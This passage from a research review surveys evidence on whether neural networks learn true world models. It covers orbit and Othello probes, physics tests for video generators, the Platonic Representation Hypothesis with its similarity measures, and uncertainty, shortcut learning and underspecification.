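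In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 received a planet's coordinates and ten of its 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their estimates for the remaining values were poor. The models had no doubt learned Newton's law from textbooks, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. These models are now several generations old.

### States with the same legal moves

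If the networks don't rely on the true state, they may rely on something coarser. On the line, they tended to merge positions that allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues found the same tendency in Othello, where the networks merged different boards that give the player the same legal moves.

The transformer scored 0.63 for telling apart Othello boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves. All five network designs showed a gap in the same direction, both in Othello and on the line. The researchers also trained networks to output the whole board. Even when a network got some discs wrong, its board often allowed exactly the right moves.

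This may be consistent with the finding that a linear probe can read nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT's activity. An ordinary probe learns which parts of the activity to use from a large number of labelled boards. In the inductive bias probe, each copy of the network gets only 100 labelled examples, so it has to rely on whatever is most prominent in its activity. Training to predict moves would make legal moves prominent, but an ordinary probe could still recover the full board.

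The probe's scores can also miss useful knowledge. Training on Othello moves didn't improve the transformer's scores on either check, but it raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which player has more discs from 75 to 96 per cent and helped on two other new tasks about the board. Across designs, networks with better probe scores tended to do better on these tasks, although the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 and came from only a few networks.

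### What retraining can hide

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that the inductive bias probe changes the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared retraining with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged, on 50 sets of orbits from outside the training conditions.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
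|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the untouched network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Linear probe on the input alone | 0.45 | 65% |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The network contained information about the force before retraining, but retraining damaged that information. Internò and colleagues found that retraining changed the deeper layers most and made speed and distance harder to read from them. They attribute this to narrow retraining data, in which every star had the same mass. Narrow data can't fully explain the original result, because the solar systems in the formula search had stars of many different masses.

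Reading a force from a network is also weaker evidence that it has learned a law of gravity than it seems. A network that predicts the next position has to encode that position, and comparing three successive positions gives the planet's acceleration without any such law. The linear probe may have relied on this comparison. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the probe's output contains a 1/r² term, but also an extra term that depends on the distance and the star's mass.

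The reported law is cleaner for a simulated layer of turbulent gas. According to the probe's readings, the energy is 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the probe had to do little more than multiply it by a constant.

Their most useful test of the method was a simulated supernova, which the network predicted badly. The linear probe also failed, with an average error of 140 per cent, but retraining the whole network reduced the error to 18 per cent. Retraining can therefore lead us to overestimate what a network had already learned, as well as underestimate it.

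The two teams are partly measuring different things. A linear probe tests whether information is present in the network, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network uses it when learning something new. A scientist who adapts a network to a new problem needs the network to use the information. If training on a few hundred examples of a force makes the network lose its information about distance, then that information didn't help the scientist, even though it was present before.

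### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the design of the experiment, starting with the bins. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn from the data how the bins are arranged in space, even that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe recovered the bins' coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, a network can hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

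More bins make this problem worse. In a simpler test with one coordinate that moves back and forth, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much training data for an equally good map. The poor map is consistent with the linear probe's success on the same kind of network, because Liu and colleagues examined the input layer and Internò and colleagues got their best readings from much deeper layers.

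Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well, probably because errors build up over successive predictions and can send the simulated planet into the Sun or far out into space. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of data they tried.

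The network still didn't learn forces accurately until the researchers changed how many earlier positions it could see.

| Measure | Last 100 positions | Last 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the ellipse, read by linear probes (R²) | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Force, read by linear probes (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| Long-range forecasts | more accurate | less accurate |

With a long view of the past, the network learned something like Kepler's method. With only two positions, it learned something like Newton's. Basic mechanics explains why. For short time steps of length Δt,

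next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network given two positions can get the first two terms by simple arithmetic. To predict accurately, it must also compute the acceleration, which here depends on the distance from the sun. A network given 100 positions can instead fit a curve through all of them, which makes its forecasts less sensitive to an error in any one position.

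### Did the network find the law, or did the designers supply it?

Liu and colleagues show that an ordinary transformer can learn how a force varies with distance without having the formula built in. The only constraint they added was a limit on how far back in its input it could attend. Earlier researchers had recovered gravity from orbits by building Newton's laws of motion into the network, which is a much stronger hint.

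But the researchers limited the model to two positions because they knew that in Newton's mechanics a position and a velocity determine what happens next. Training alone would have favoured a longer history, since it gave better forecasts. Somebody also had to decide in advance to look for forces and ellipses with the linear probes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation and suggest that an independent "AI physicist" would need another program to search its internal activity for simple laws.

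Two positions were enough only because every star in the data had the same mass. In the original experiment, the star's mass varied tenfold. Two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls on it, so the network would have needed at least three positions. The right limit therefore depends on facts about the system that a scientist studying something new might not know.

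The Kepler-like network also captures the planet's full state, because when the sun's pull is known, a planet's ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel determine its velocity. Both networks could therefore contain the same facts in different forms. The difference would matter if something pushed a planet off its course, because the old ellipse would no longer apply but the law of force would. No planet in the training data received such a push, so the data did not favour learning the force over the ellipse.

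This suggests another way to get a network to learn the law. Researchers could still show it a long stretch of the past, but train it on planets that occasionally get a push from a passing star or a rocket engine. Fitting one ellipse to the whole past would then give bad forecasts. As with agents that face many goals, greater variety might make the designers' restriction unnecessary. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the law would handle unfamiliar situations better, but their experiments don't test this.

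### Physics tests for video generators

The same problem is harder for video generators. They learn from recordings of objects that fall, roll, melt and collide, and some researchers hope to use them as simulators for robots. In October 2026, Gao, Liu and colleagues tested eight generators on 40 tasks in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*. Each task provided a starting image and a description of what should happen. Each generator produced four videos per task, for a total of 1,280.

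The tests use quantities that can be measured in a video without knowing its scale. For instance, a ball thrown upwards at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before landing, whatever its speed. Two pendulums of the same length should take the same time to swing back and forth, even if their weights differ. These physical measurements make up 85 per cent of the score. The rest comes from an AI model that checks whether the required objects and events are visible and consistent. A video that does badly on this check gets a physical score of zero.

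The best generator, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89. The lowest score was 18.81. Results varied enormously between tasks:

- When connected vessels had to settle at the same water level, all eight generators scored between 93 and 99.
- In free fall, every video passed the visual check, but the average score was only 26.6. The ball fell convincingly, but the distance it covered didn't grow with the square of the time.
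- When floating ice with a stone inside melted, every generator got a physical score of zero. The water level should drop, because the stone displaces its own weight in water while it floats but only its own volume after it sinks.

Gao and colleagues also scored 480 computer animations that followed the laws exactly. Their average physical score was 97.5, so the measurements work well on clean images. When the scores were used to rank two generated videos, the ranking matched a human judge's in 52 per cent of cases, while two human judges agreed in 57 per cent. People evidently find it hard to judge physics by eye, which is a good reason to measure it.

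A video can lose most of its points because the ball vanished, the ice never melted, or a falling ball didn't speed up as it should, so the overall score isn't the percentage of physical laws that the generator has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) usefully separates estimating the present state from predicting how it will change. One image of a ball in flight shows where the ball is but not how fast it is moving, so a generator could have learned the laws of motion perfectly and still produce the wrong flight. Free fall is a more revealing test, because the task specifies that the ball starts at rest.

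### A lamp in an earthquake

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) separates accurate prediction from learning the law behind the data. The study further trained six existing video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The generators received the ceiling's movement and had to produce the lamp's. The loss measured only how closely they reproduced the videos. Before this training, none of them produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

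The researchers tested three features of the motion, each of which requires a more complete model than the one before:

- Resonance: the lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural rhythm.
- The arc: the rod is rigid, so the lamp must rise as it swings to either side.
- Softening: wide swings take longer than narrow ones, by 7.1 per cent at 60 degrees compared with 10 degrees.

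After seeing two seconds of earlier motion, five of the six generators reproduced all three. The sixth reproduced only resonance. Softening is the most impressive result because it was barely visible in the training videos. It accounted for 0.74 per cent of the squared displacement of the swing, and only 1 per cent of the training clips contained swings beyond 45 degrees. The test was fairly lenient, however. A generator passed if its result was closer to the correct result than to that of a simpler model without the feature, so it could pass even if it got the size of the effect quite wrong.

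To test whether the generators had copied the rhythm of the preceding two seconds of motion, the researchers replaced those seconds with the motion of an artificial pendulum whose wide and narrow swings take equally long. Most of the softening remained, so the generators must have produced that part themselves.

When the generators received just one image of a lamp held out to one side, only Wan still reproduced the softening, and it did so in three of four runs with different random seeds. Some of the others made the swing shrink or gave it the wrong rhythm. In videos by another generator, Hunyuan, a lamp released at 60 degrees stayed frozen in mid-air. But when Hunyuan received two seconds of swinging that ended in exactly the same position, the lamp kept swinging, and its wide swings correctly took longer than narrow ones.

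The second test rules out the explanation that Hunyuan's lamp froze because the generator had learned nothing about gravity, since both tests used the same network and the same lamp position. All the training videos began with the lamp at rest, so a single image of a lamp far out to one side was unfamiliar, and Hunyuan apparently did not process it as the start of a swing.

The October benchmark also tested Wan and Hunyuan, which scored 36 and 32 with one image and no extra training. Those scores don't set a limit on what the same networks can learn about motion, though we can't tell from the lamp study how much the generators had learned before their extra training.

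Li and colleagues also trained two smaller networks from scratch on the lamp videos. These networks fitted the data best but were the least able to apply what they had learned in a new scene. Their errors on similar videos were about half as large as Wan's, and they reproduced the softening when given two seconds of earlier motion. But given a single image of a lamp at 45 or 60 degrees, they couldn't preserve its shape. They also merged three lamps into one, because every training video had a single lamp in the middle. All six of the larger generators kept the lamps separate.

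### Missing states and missing laws

The best way to test whether a missing state causes a failure is to supply it and see what improves. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did this on their cart-and-pole task, where the systems normally worked from camera images. Positions were easy to read from the images, but velocities were not. They gave the systems the true velocities at the start and measured how well the predicted encoding matched the real one ten steps later. For TD-MPC2, the match rose from 30 to 81 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for a version that received the full physical state instead of images. Missing velocities therefore caused much of its short-range failure. LeWM also improved, but DreamerV3 did not, and the systems that improved still fell short of the versions that received the full state.

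The remaining gap could come from the law or from how the state is presented. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this by giving LeWM the complete physical state, scrambled reversibly so that no information was lost. The system could still control the cart after one round of scrambling, but not after two. As with the bins in the orbit experiment, a network may fail to learn simple dynamics because its inputs make them look complicated.

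Other tests don't show why the models fail. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained video models to predict the effects of actions in eight simulated environments. They then changed the conditions, for example by using a larger cloth or moving a robot arm to places it hadn't reached in training. Errors barely changed for a simple two-part arm, but for a more complicated robot arm, errors in the moving parts of the image quadrupled. When the amount of water in a cup changed, some of it occasionally disappeared during pouring. Xue and colleagues infer that the models still rely heavily on visual patterns instead of physics. That may be right, but the pixel errors could come from a wrong law, a wrong estimate of the arm's position or a badly drawn cloth.

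Li and colleagues found a failure that is much harder to attribute to the state. They trained Wan on videos of a block that rocks from side to side during an earthquake and loses speed each time it hits the floor. In the generated videos, the block lost only about 31 per cent as much speed as it should have, and the loss stayed below half the true amount even when the researchers kept replacing the generated past with the true one. Wan's compressed video format preserved the impacts almost perfectly, so compression wasn't the cause either. Wan seems to have learned the smooth rocking but not the collisions. The researchers suggest that an impact may be too brief to influence training much, whereas softening affects every swing.

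Supplying the true past reduced the overall error in the block's movement by about a fifth, even though the impacts were still wrong. By contrast, removing a small part of the network's extra training for the lamp made the lamp error 4.5 times as large, mainly because the network now treated the rod as too short, but it still reproduced the resonance, the arc and the softening.

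## Do different networks converge on the same representation?

If many different networks came to represent the world in the same way, one explanation would be that they were all getting closer to the truth. In a well-known paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different designs, training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and networks increasingly recover the reality behind them.

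Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

- More tasks: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks that do more have less room to differ.
- Larger models: if there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, while small networks settle for different approximations.
- A bias towards simplicity: a large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones, and this tendency may grow with size.

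The first cause resembles the theorems on agents with many goals. Nayebi, for example, proves that agents with low regret on the same tests must share the distinctions those tests require.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of separate events, and each event has exactly one picture and exactly one word, so neither pictures nor words lose any information. A learner has to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The best solution gives each pair a similarity that equals, up to a constant,

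log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together. Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear 10 per cent of the time, and appear together 5 per cent of the time. If they were unrelated, they would appear together only 1 per cent of the time, so their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. A learner that saw only pictures and one that read only words would both arrive at this number.

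Real observations lose information. The caption "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs, and no photograph can fully express a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that more detailed captions made the representations in language and vision models more alike.

Even in the idealised world, the learners recover only which events tend to occur together. The similarities would be the same if every sequence of events ran backwards, so a learner can't tell from them whether lightning comes before thunder. Two networks could therefore converge completely on this representation and still lack the transition function that a planner needs.

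### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks can encode the same information in different numbers, so researchers usually compare which inputs have similar representations in each network. To calculate mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, they find the k inputs closest to each input in each network, calculate the fraction that the two sets have in common, and average this fraction over all inputs.

For example, suppose one network receives photographs of five things and another receives their names, and each network places the things along a line.

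| Thing | Position in the photograph network | Position in the name network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 4 |
| Horse | 3 | 5 |
| Car | 10 | 11 |
| Lorry | 12 | 16 |

With k = 1, the dog's nearest neighbour is the cat in the first network and the horse in the second. The other four things have the same nearest neighbour in both, so the overlap is 4/5, or 0.8.

Huh and colleagues used this measure on 78 vision models and found that models that solved more visual tasks were more similar to each other. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it resembled the vision models. Language models that were more similar to a strong vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

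But the overlap between vision and language models reached only 0.16, so even the best pairs shared, on average, fewer than two of the ten neighbours in each list. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### Similarity by chance

To interpret a score, we need to know what unrelated networks would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the chance level for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. This is 1/4 in the example with five things, and 0.01 when k = 10 and n = 1,001. A score of 0.16 on about a thousand pictures is therefore far above chance.

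Other measures have much higher chance levels. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities of all pairs of inputs at once, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a wide network, which encodes each input in a long list of numbers, most inputs may be about equally far apart. Two such networks can look alike even if each picture comes with the wrong caption. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the chance level as

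√(d₁ × d₂) / (n − 1),

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the two networks spread their activity. For 1,001 inputs, the chance level is 0.1 if both networks use 100 dimensions and 0.4 if both use 400.

Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304. The highest of many chance scores tends to be well above the average, so deeper networks can appear more alike just because they have more layers.

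Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions and repeating the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold that shuffled captions exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

(raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the raw score is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, for instance, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.33.

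Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Better language models matched the vision models more closely on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between inputs. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

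Shi and colleagues object that this correction can hide a real trend. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, which gives a corrected score of 0.375. A larger model has a raw score of 0.6, from a layer whose chance level is also 0.2. If the researchers had chosen that layer in advance, the larger model's corrected score would be 0.5. But if they search over layers and another layer has a chance level of 0.45, the threshold rises to about 0.45 and the corrected score drops to 0.27.

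Something like this seems to have happened with the LLaMA family of language models, where the correction turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the trend in CKA kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

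Neighbour overlap uses only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, while CKA uses all inputs and depends on how similar they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences with a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

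In the example with five things, both networks have the same tree, with links from cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car and car to lorry, even though the distances differ. In the first network, the horse is 3.5 times as far from the car as the lorry is, but in the second it is only 1.2 times as far.

You et al. found that in all 204 pairs of models, the two models' trees matched better than chance, and the match was generally closer for larger models. They then gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the two networks. Under a mild version of this test, a link whose lengths differed by 10 per cent kept about 39 per cent of its weight. The neighbour score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the tree score to 35 per cent. Under a test ten times as strict, both scores fell to about 6 per cent.

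These falls are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by 15 to 20 per cent on average. That is weak agreement if most inputs in a wide network are already about equally far apart. The trend with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, so there is much less evidence that distances converge.

The tree measure mostly repeats the finding about neighbours because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links make up three of the four in the example with five things, and about 88 per cent of the shared links in the real comparisons. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with size.

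Neighbour overlap also depends on how finely it compares inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger test sets if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same. Among 1,000 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a dog are the closest 1 per cent, and may simply be other dogs. Among a million, they are the closest 0.001 per cent, and two networks can share them only if they agree on fine details. When k grows in proportion to the test set, the overlap stays nearly stable. The networks seem to agree much more on rough categories than on the details within them.

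Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks could agree on which objects are neighbours without agreeing on the distances between objects. In their account, an object has a small number of attributes, and a network represents it approximately as a weighted sum of them. A husky and a wolf share so many attributes that they will be close together under almost any reasonable weights. How far each is from a lorry depends on the weights, which vary with the network's design and training. They also found that models agree more about common words than rare ones. The errors in a word's representation seem to shrink with the square root of its frequency, so a word four times as common would have errors half as large.

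Different distances don't always mean the networks have learned different facts. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, two training objectives can produce distances in exactly the same order but on different scales. For example, squared distances of 1 and 2 in one learner could become 1.26 and 1.73 in the other. In another simplified model, the random starting numbers affect the final distances, and more data doesn't remove the effect. Several predictions failed in their experiments on trained networks that didn't meet these assumptions, so the proofs may not explain the distances in large models.

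### Two drawings of a skull

Networks can also produce the same output in very different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so its outputs for all positions make up the whole picture. Researchers can also draw the activity of each internal unit as a picture to see how the network builds the skull.

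The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked and the software made new ones by varying the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues made the second by giving a network of the same design new random weights and training it in the conventional way to copy the skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical.

The first network represents the skull's symmetry from its early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single number in the network can adjust the mouth or make the skull wink, and the result is still a skull. In the second network, the two halves become symmetrical only in the last layer, and changing a single number produces a meaningless distortion. Looking at combinations of units did not reveal a hidden order either. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's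 representation a "fractured entangled representation", because it stores one regularity in separate pieces and ties together features that should be independent.

The experiment shows that two networks can give the same output for every possible input without having similar representations. It also shows that training with a bias towards simplicity can miss a simple solution that the network can express. But it is weak evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns networks that perform many tasks. Each of these networks draws one picture, and training on thousands of different symmetrical faces might have favoured representing symmetry only once. The first network also came from an unusual search guided by people.

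Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They accept that such mistakes become harder to find in larger models, but argue that the fractures may remain, since the second skull network makes no visible mistakes either. That is possible, but correct answers can't settle the question, so researchers have to look inside the models.

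### From agreement to truth

Whether complete agreement between two networks would be evidence of truth depends on whether they could have made the same mistakes. If two networks each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68 per cent of the questions, and 94 per cent of the shared answers will be right. If both instead copy their answers from one source that is right 80 per cent of the time, they will agree on every question, but only 80 per cent of the shared answers will be right.

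Real networks are far from independent, because developers often train them on overlapping text and pictures from the internet, using similar designs and objectives. Pictures and captions aren't independent evidence either, because people decide what to photograph and what to write about it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for humanlike systems, and the hardware available to them, may also have made networks more alike.

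In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that representations from text, images, sound and brain recordings share a common structure, but reject the Platonic conclusion. The structure may come from the algorithms that produce the representations, from how human brains process information, or from the conditions on Earth in which people produced all the data. In the last case, the structure could be accurate about human surroundings without being universal.

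Comparing models with brains doesn't avoid this problem. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and found that larger language models often predict brain activity better. But in one of those studies, this advantage shrank or reversed after correcting for the models' width. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so their similarity to human brains could simply reflect how people describe things.

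Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, provide evidence that both objectives and designs matter. On top of each of several existing vision models, they trained a separate predictor of the same design to forecast the vision model's output after an action. The predictors' neighbour overlap with a reference predictor was usually lower at first than the overlap between the vision models themselves, but it often rose as training continued. Some of the predictors' similarity therefore seems to come from training on a shared objective, not just from the vision models.

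The predictor built on ResNet, an older type of vision model, remained the least similar to the reference, which used a transformer. It also planned badly on most tasks, but poor performance can't fully explain its low similarity. In a maze, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time. Predictors built on three larger versions of the reference's vision model succeeded 72 to 74 per cent of the time, yet they were much more similar to the reference. Two networks can therefore do a task about equally well without converging, at least over the training period Li and colleagues studied.

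### Agreement on wrong answers

If networks become alike because they represent reality correctly, they should be most alike where they succeed. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this on 800 problems in science, common sense, mathematics and popular misconceptions. In their main comparison of 14 language models, the models' representations were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was 0.645 on the hard problems and 0.584 on the easy ones.

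CKA was not corrected for chance in this comparison, but chance can't explain the difference in neighbour overlap, because its chance level is only about 0.02 for both groups. The pattern was clear for science and popular misconceptions, negligible for common sense and reversed for mathematics, where the models were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work similarly. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

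Untrained networks were also more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612. Untrained networks contain no information about the world, so a high raw score can come from the design of the networks and the way they process text. The results show that similarity is a poor guide to whether the models are right. They don't show that the models share false beliefs, because similar activity on a hard problem may only mean that the models are all uncertain of the answer.

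### How to tell the explanations apart

The best test would use a simulated world in which researchers know the true states and control what each network learns from. The small processes used to study belief states would be a good start. Researchers could train networks of different designs on separate sets of records, then measure how closely their representations match each other and the true states.

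They could then put the same false pattern in all the records. For example, suppose a lamp and a buzzer work independently, but the records omit every occasion when only one is on. If all the networks treated the two as one signal, they would agree but be wrong. If each network instead received records with different gaps, shared mistakes would be less likely, and any remaining agreement would be better evidence of a real pattern.

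Other comparisons could separate the effects of data, objectives and designs. Researchers could train some networks to predict the next observation and others to choose actions, using the same records for both. They could also train the same design on two different worlds. If these networks were as alike as networks trained on one world, their similarity would have to come from the design or the training method. Untrained networks would provide a baseline for every comparison.

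Researchers also need to check whether the networks use what they share, as Landau and Keren advise. Li and colleagues partly tested this by inserting layers from one predictor into another, with small trained adapters between them. For several pairs of good predictors, the combined system could still plan well. The predictors in each of these pairs must therefore encode information in compatible ways, although they could do so even if both had learned the same mistake.

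Usama and Chang looked for signals that predict whether a model's answer is correct. A probe trained on one model predicted this for another with 66 per cent accuracy, only slightly better than the 63 per cent achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the signals changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers on average, depending on how the test was run. Two networks can have similar information without relying on it. A stronger test would edit the same feature in both and check whether their predictions change in the same way.

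## What do learned models miss when conditions change or evidence runs out?

Networks can agree with each other even when they are all about to fail, for instance because the world has changed since their training. A rise in a model's own uncertainty would be a more useful warning. Ordinary training rewards a model for representing only some kinds of uncertainty, so whether it rises depends on the kind.

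### Three kinds of uncertainty

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) distinguishes three kinds:

- Aleatory uncertainty is randomness that an analysis treats as irreducible, such as whether the robot's wheels will slip on its next move.
- Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data or better measurement could reduce, such as not knowing how often the wheels slip.
- Ontological uncertainty is about whether the model has the right variables and categories at all. A model of the line of five positions cannot express the possibility that somebody picks the robot up.

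Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance depends on the model. A coin toss normally counts as random, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance.

More of the same data doesn't always resolve uncertainty, either. If the lamp and the buzzer at the end of the line always come on together, a million more recordings won't show which triggers the other, but unscrewing the lamp once might. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that uncertainty not due to randomness can remain after any amount of the usual data and disappear after a single observation of another kind.

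### What the loss rewards

Training rewards a network for representing randomness, because the usual logarithmic loss is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. Suppose the wheels slip one time in ten. A network that gives slipping a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33. If it gives only 0.01, the average loss rises to about 0.47, because each slip then adds much more to the loss.

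Training rewards networks less consistently for representing ignorance. Take the example of a fair coin and a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails. Before the first toss, the best prediction for both is one half, so telling the coins apart doesn't reduce the loss on that toss. It does on the second toss, because the trick coin will land the same way again. Training on tosses of many such coins therefore rewards a network for representing what it doesn't yet know, as the networks in the belief-state experiments did. But if a fact never appears in the data, nothing corrects the network's guess about it. Guesses about rare events get a little correction, but the theorem on agents with many goals guarantees almost nothing about them.

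Training usually gives a model no reward for recognising that a category is missing. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs must split a total probability of 1 between them, so it might label a photograph of a horse as a dog with 95 per cent confidence. Adding a category for "something else" helps only as far as the training data include suitable examples. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a paper on machine learning in physics, contrasts known limitations, such as a detector's resolution, with faults in a model that may have gone unnoticed. It argues that physicists often need to detect such faults, and that quietly correcting for them can be the wrong goal.

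### Cues that stop working

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data, rather than on the feature its designers intended. According to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), these cues include the background of a photograph, unusual words in a text and doctors' habits in medical records. Such a model can have high average accuracy and still do very badly on some groups of cases.

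*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors often use to mark suspicious lesions. When Winkler and colleagues tested this network in 2019, it mistook 17 of 107 unmarked, harmless moles for melanoma, and 58 of the same moles when there was ink on the surrounding skin.

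The predictor with the lowest possible loss on such data would use the ink, because the doctor who drew the mark may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. This becomes a problem when the network is used in diagnosis, on lesions that no doctor has judged yet.

A network may also rely on a shortcut feature when the intended feature would have worked just as well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training as greedy, because networks learn the simplest features first and never revise that choice. Once an easy feature has reduced the loss, learning a harder one would reduce it only a little further.

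### Equal scores, different failures

D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so shortcuts aren't the whole problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training conditions.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a network has to detect whether the robot is at the right-hand end, where the lamp and buzzer always come on together. It computes

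score = a × lamp + b × buzzer,

where each signal counts as 1 when on and 0 when off. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Now the buzzer breaks. At the right-hand end, a network with a = 1 still gives a score of 1, one with a = 0.5 gives 0.5, and one with a = 0 gives 0. The random numbers at the start of training may decide which of these networks the engineer gets, and no test with a working buzzer can tell them apart.

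D'Amour and colleagues trained networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, such as comparing subgroups of patients, adding noise to images or altering one detail of an input to see whether the output changed as it should. In every application, networks with equivalent scores on ordinary tests behaved differently on the stress tests. More recently, You and colleagues trained latent world models to push a block, and runs with nearly equal prediction errors had clearly different success rates.

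Fixing underspecification should reduce accuracy less than removing a shortcut like the ink. The network that ignores the buzzer already has a perfect training score, so a designer can choose it without lowering that score. Removing the ink makes predictions on the original photographs worse.

### Have scale and broader data helped?

Broader data can include cases where a coincidence doesn't hold. A few recordings with a broken buzzer, for example, would rule out every network except the one with a = 1. The earthquake experiments gave weak evidence of this, since only the video generators with broad earlier training kept three lamps separate. But those generators were also larger than the networks that failed, so size could be the reason.

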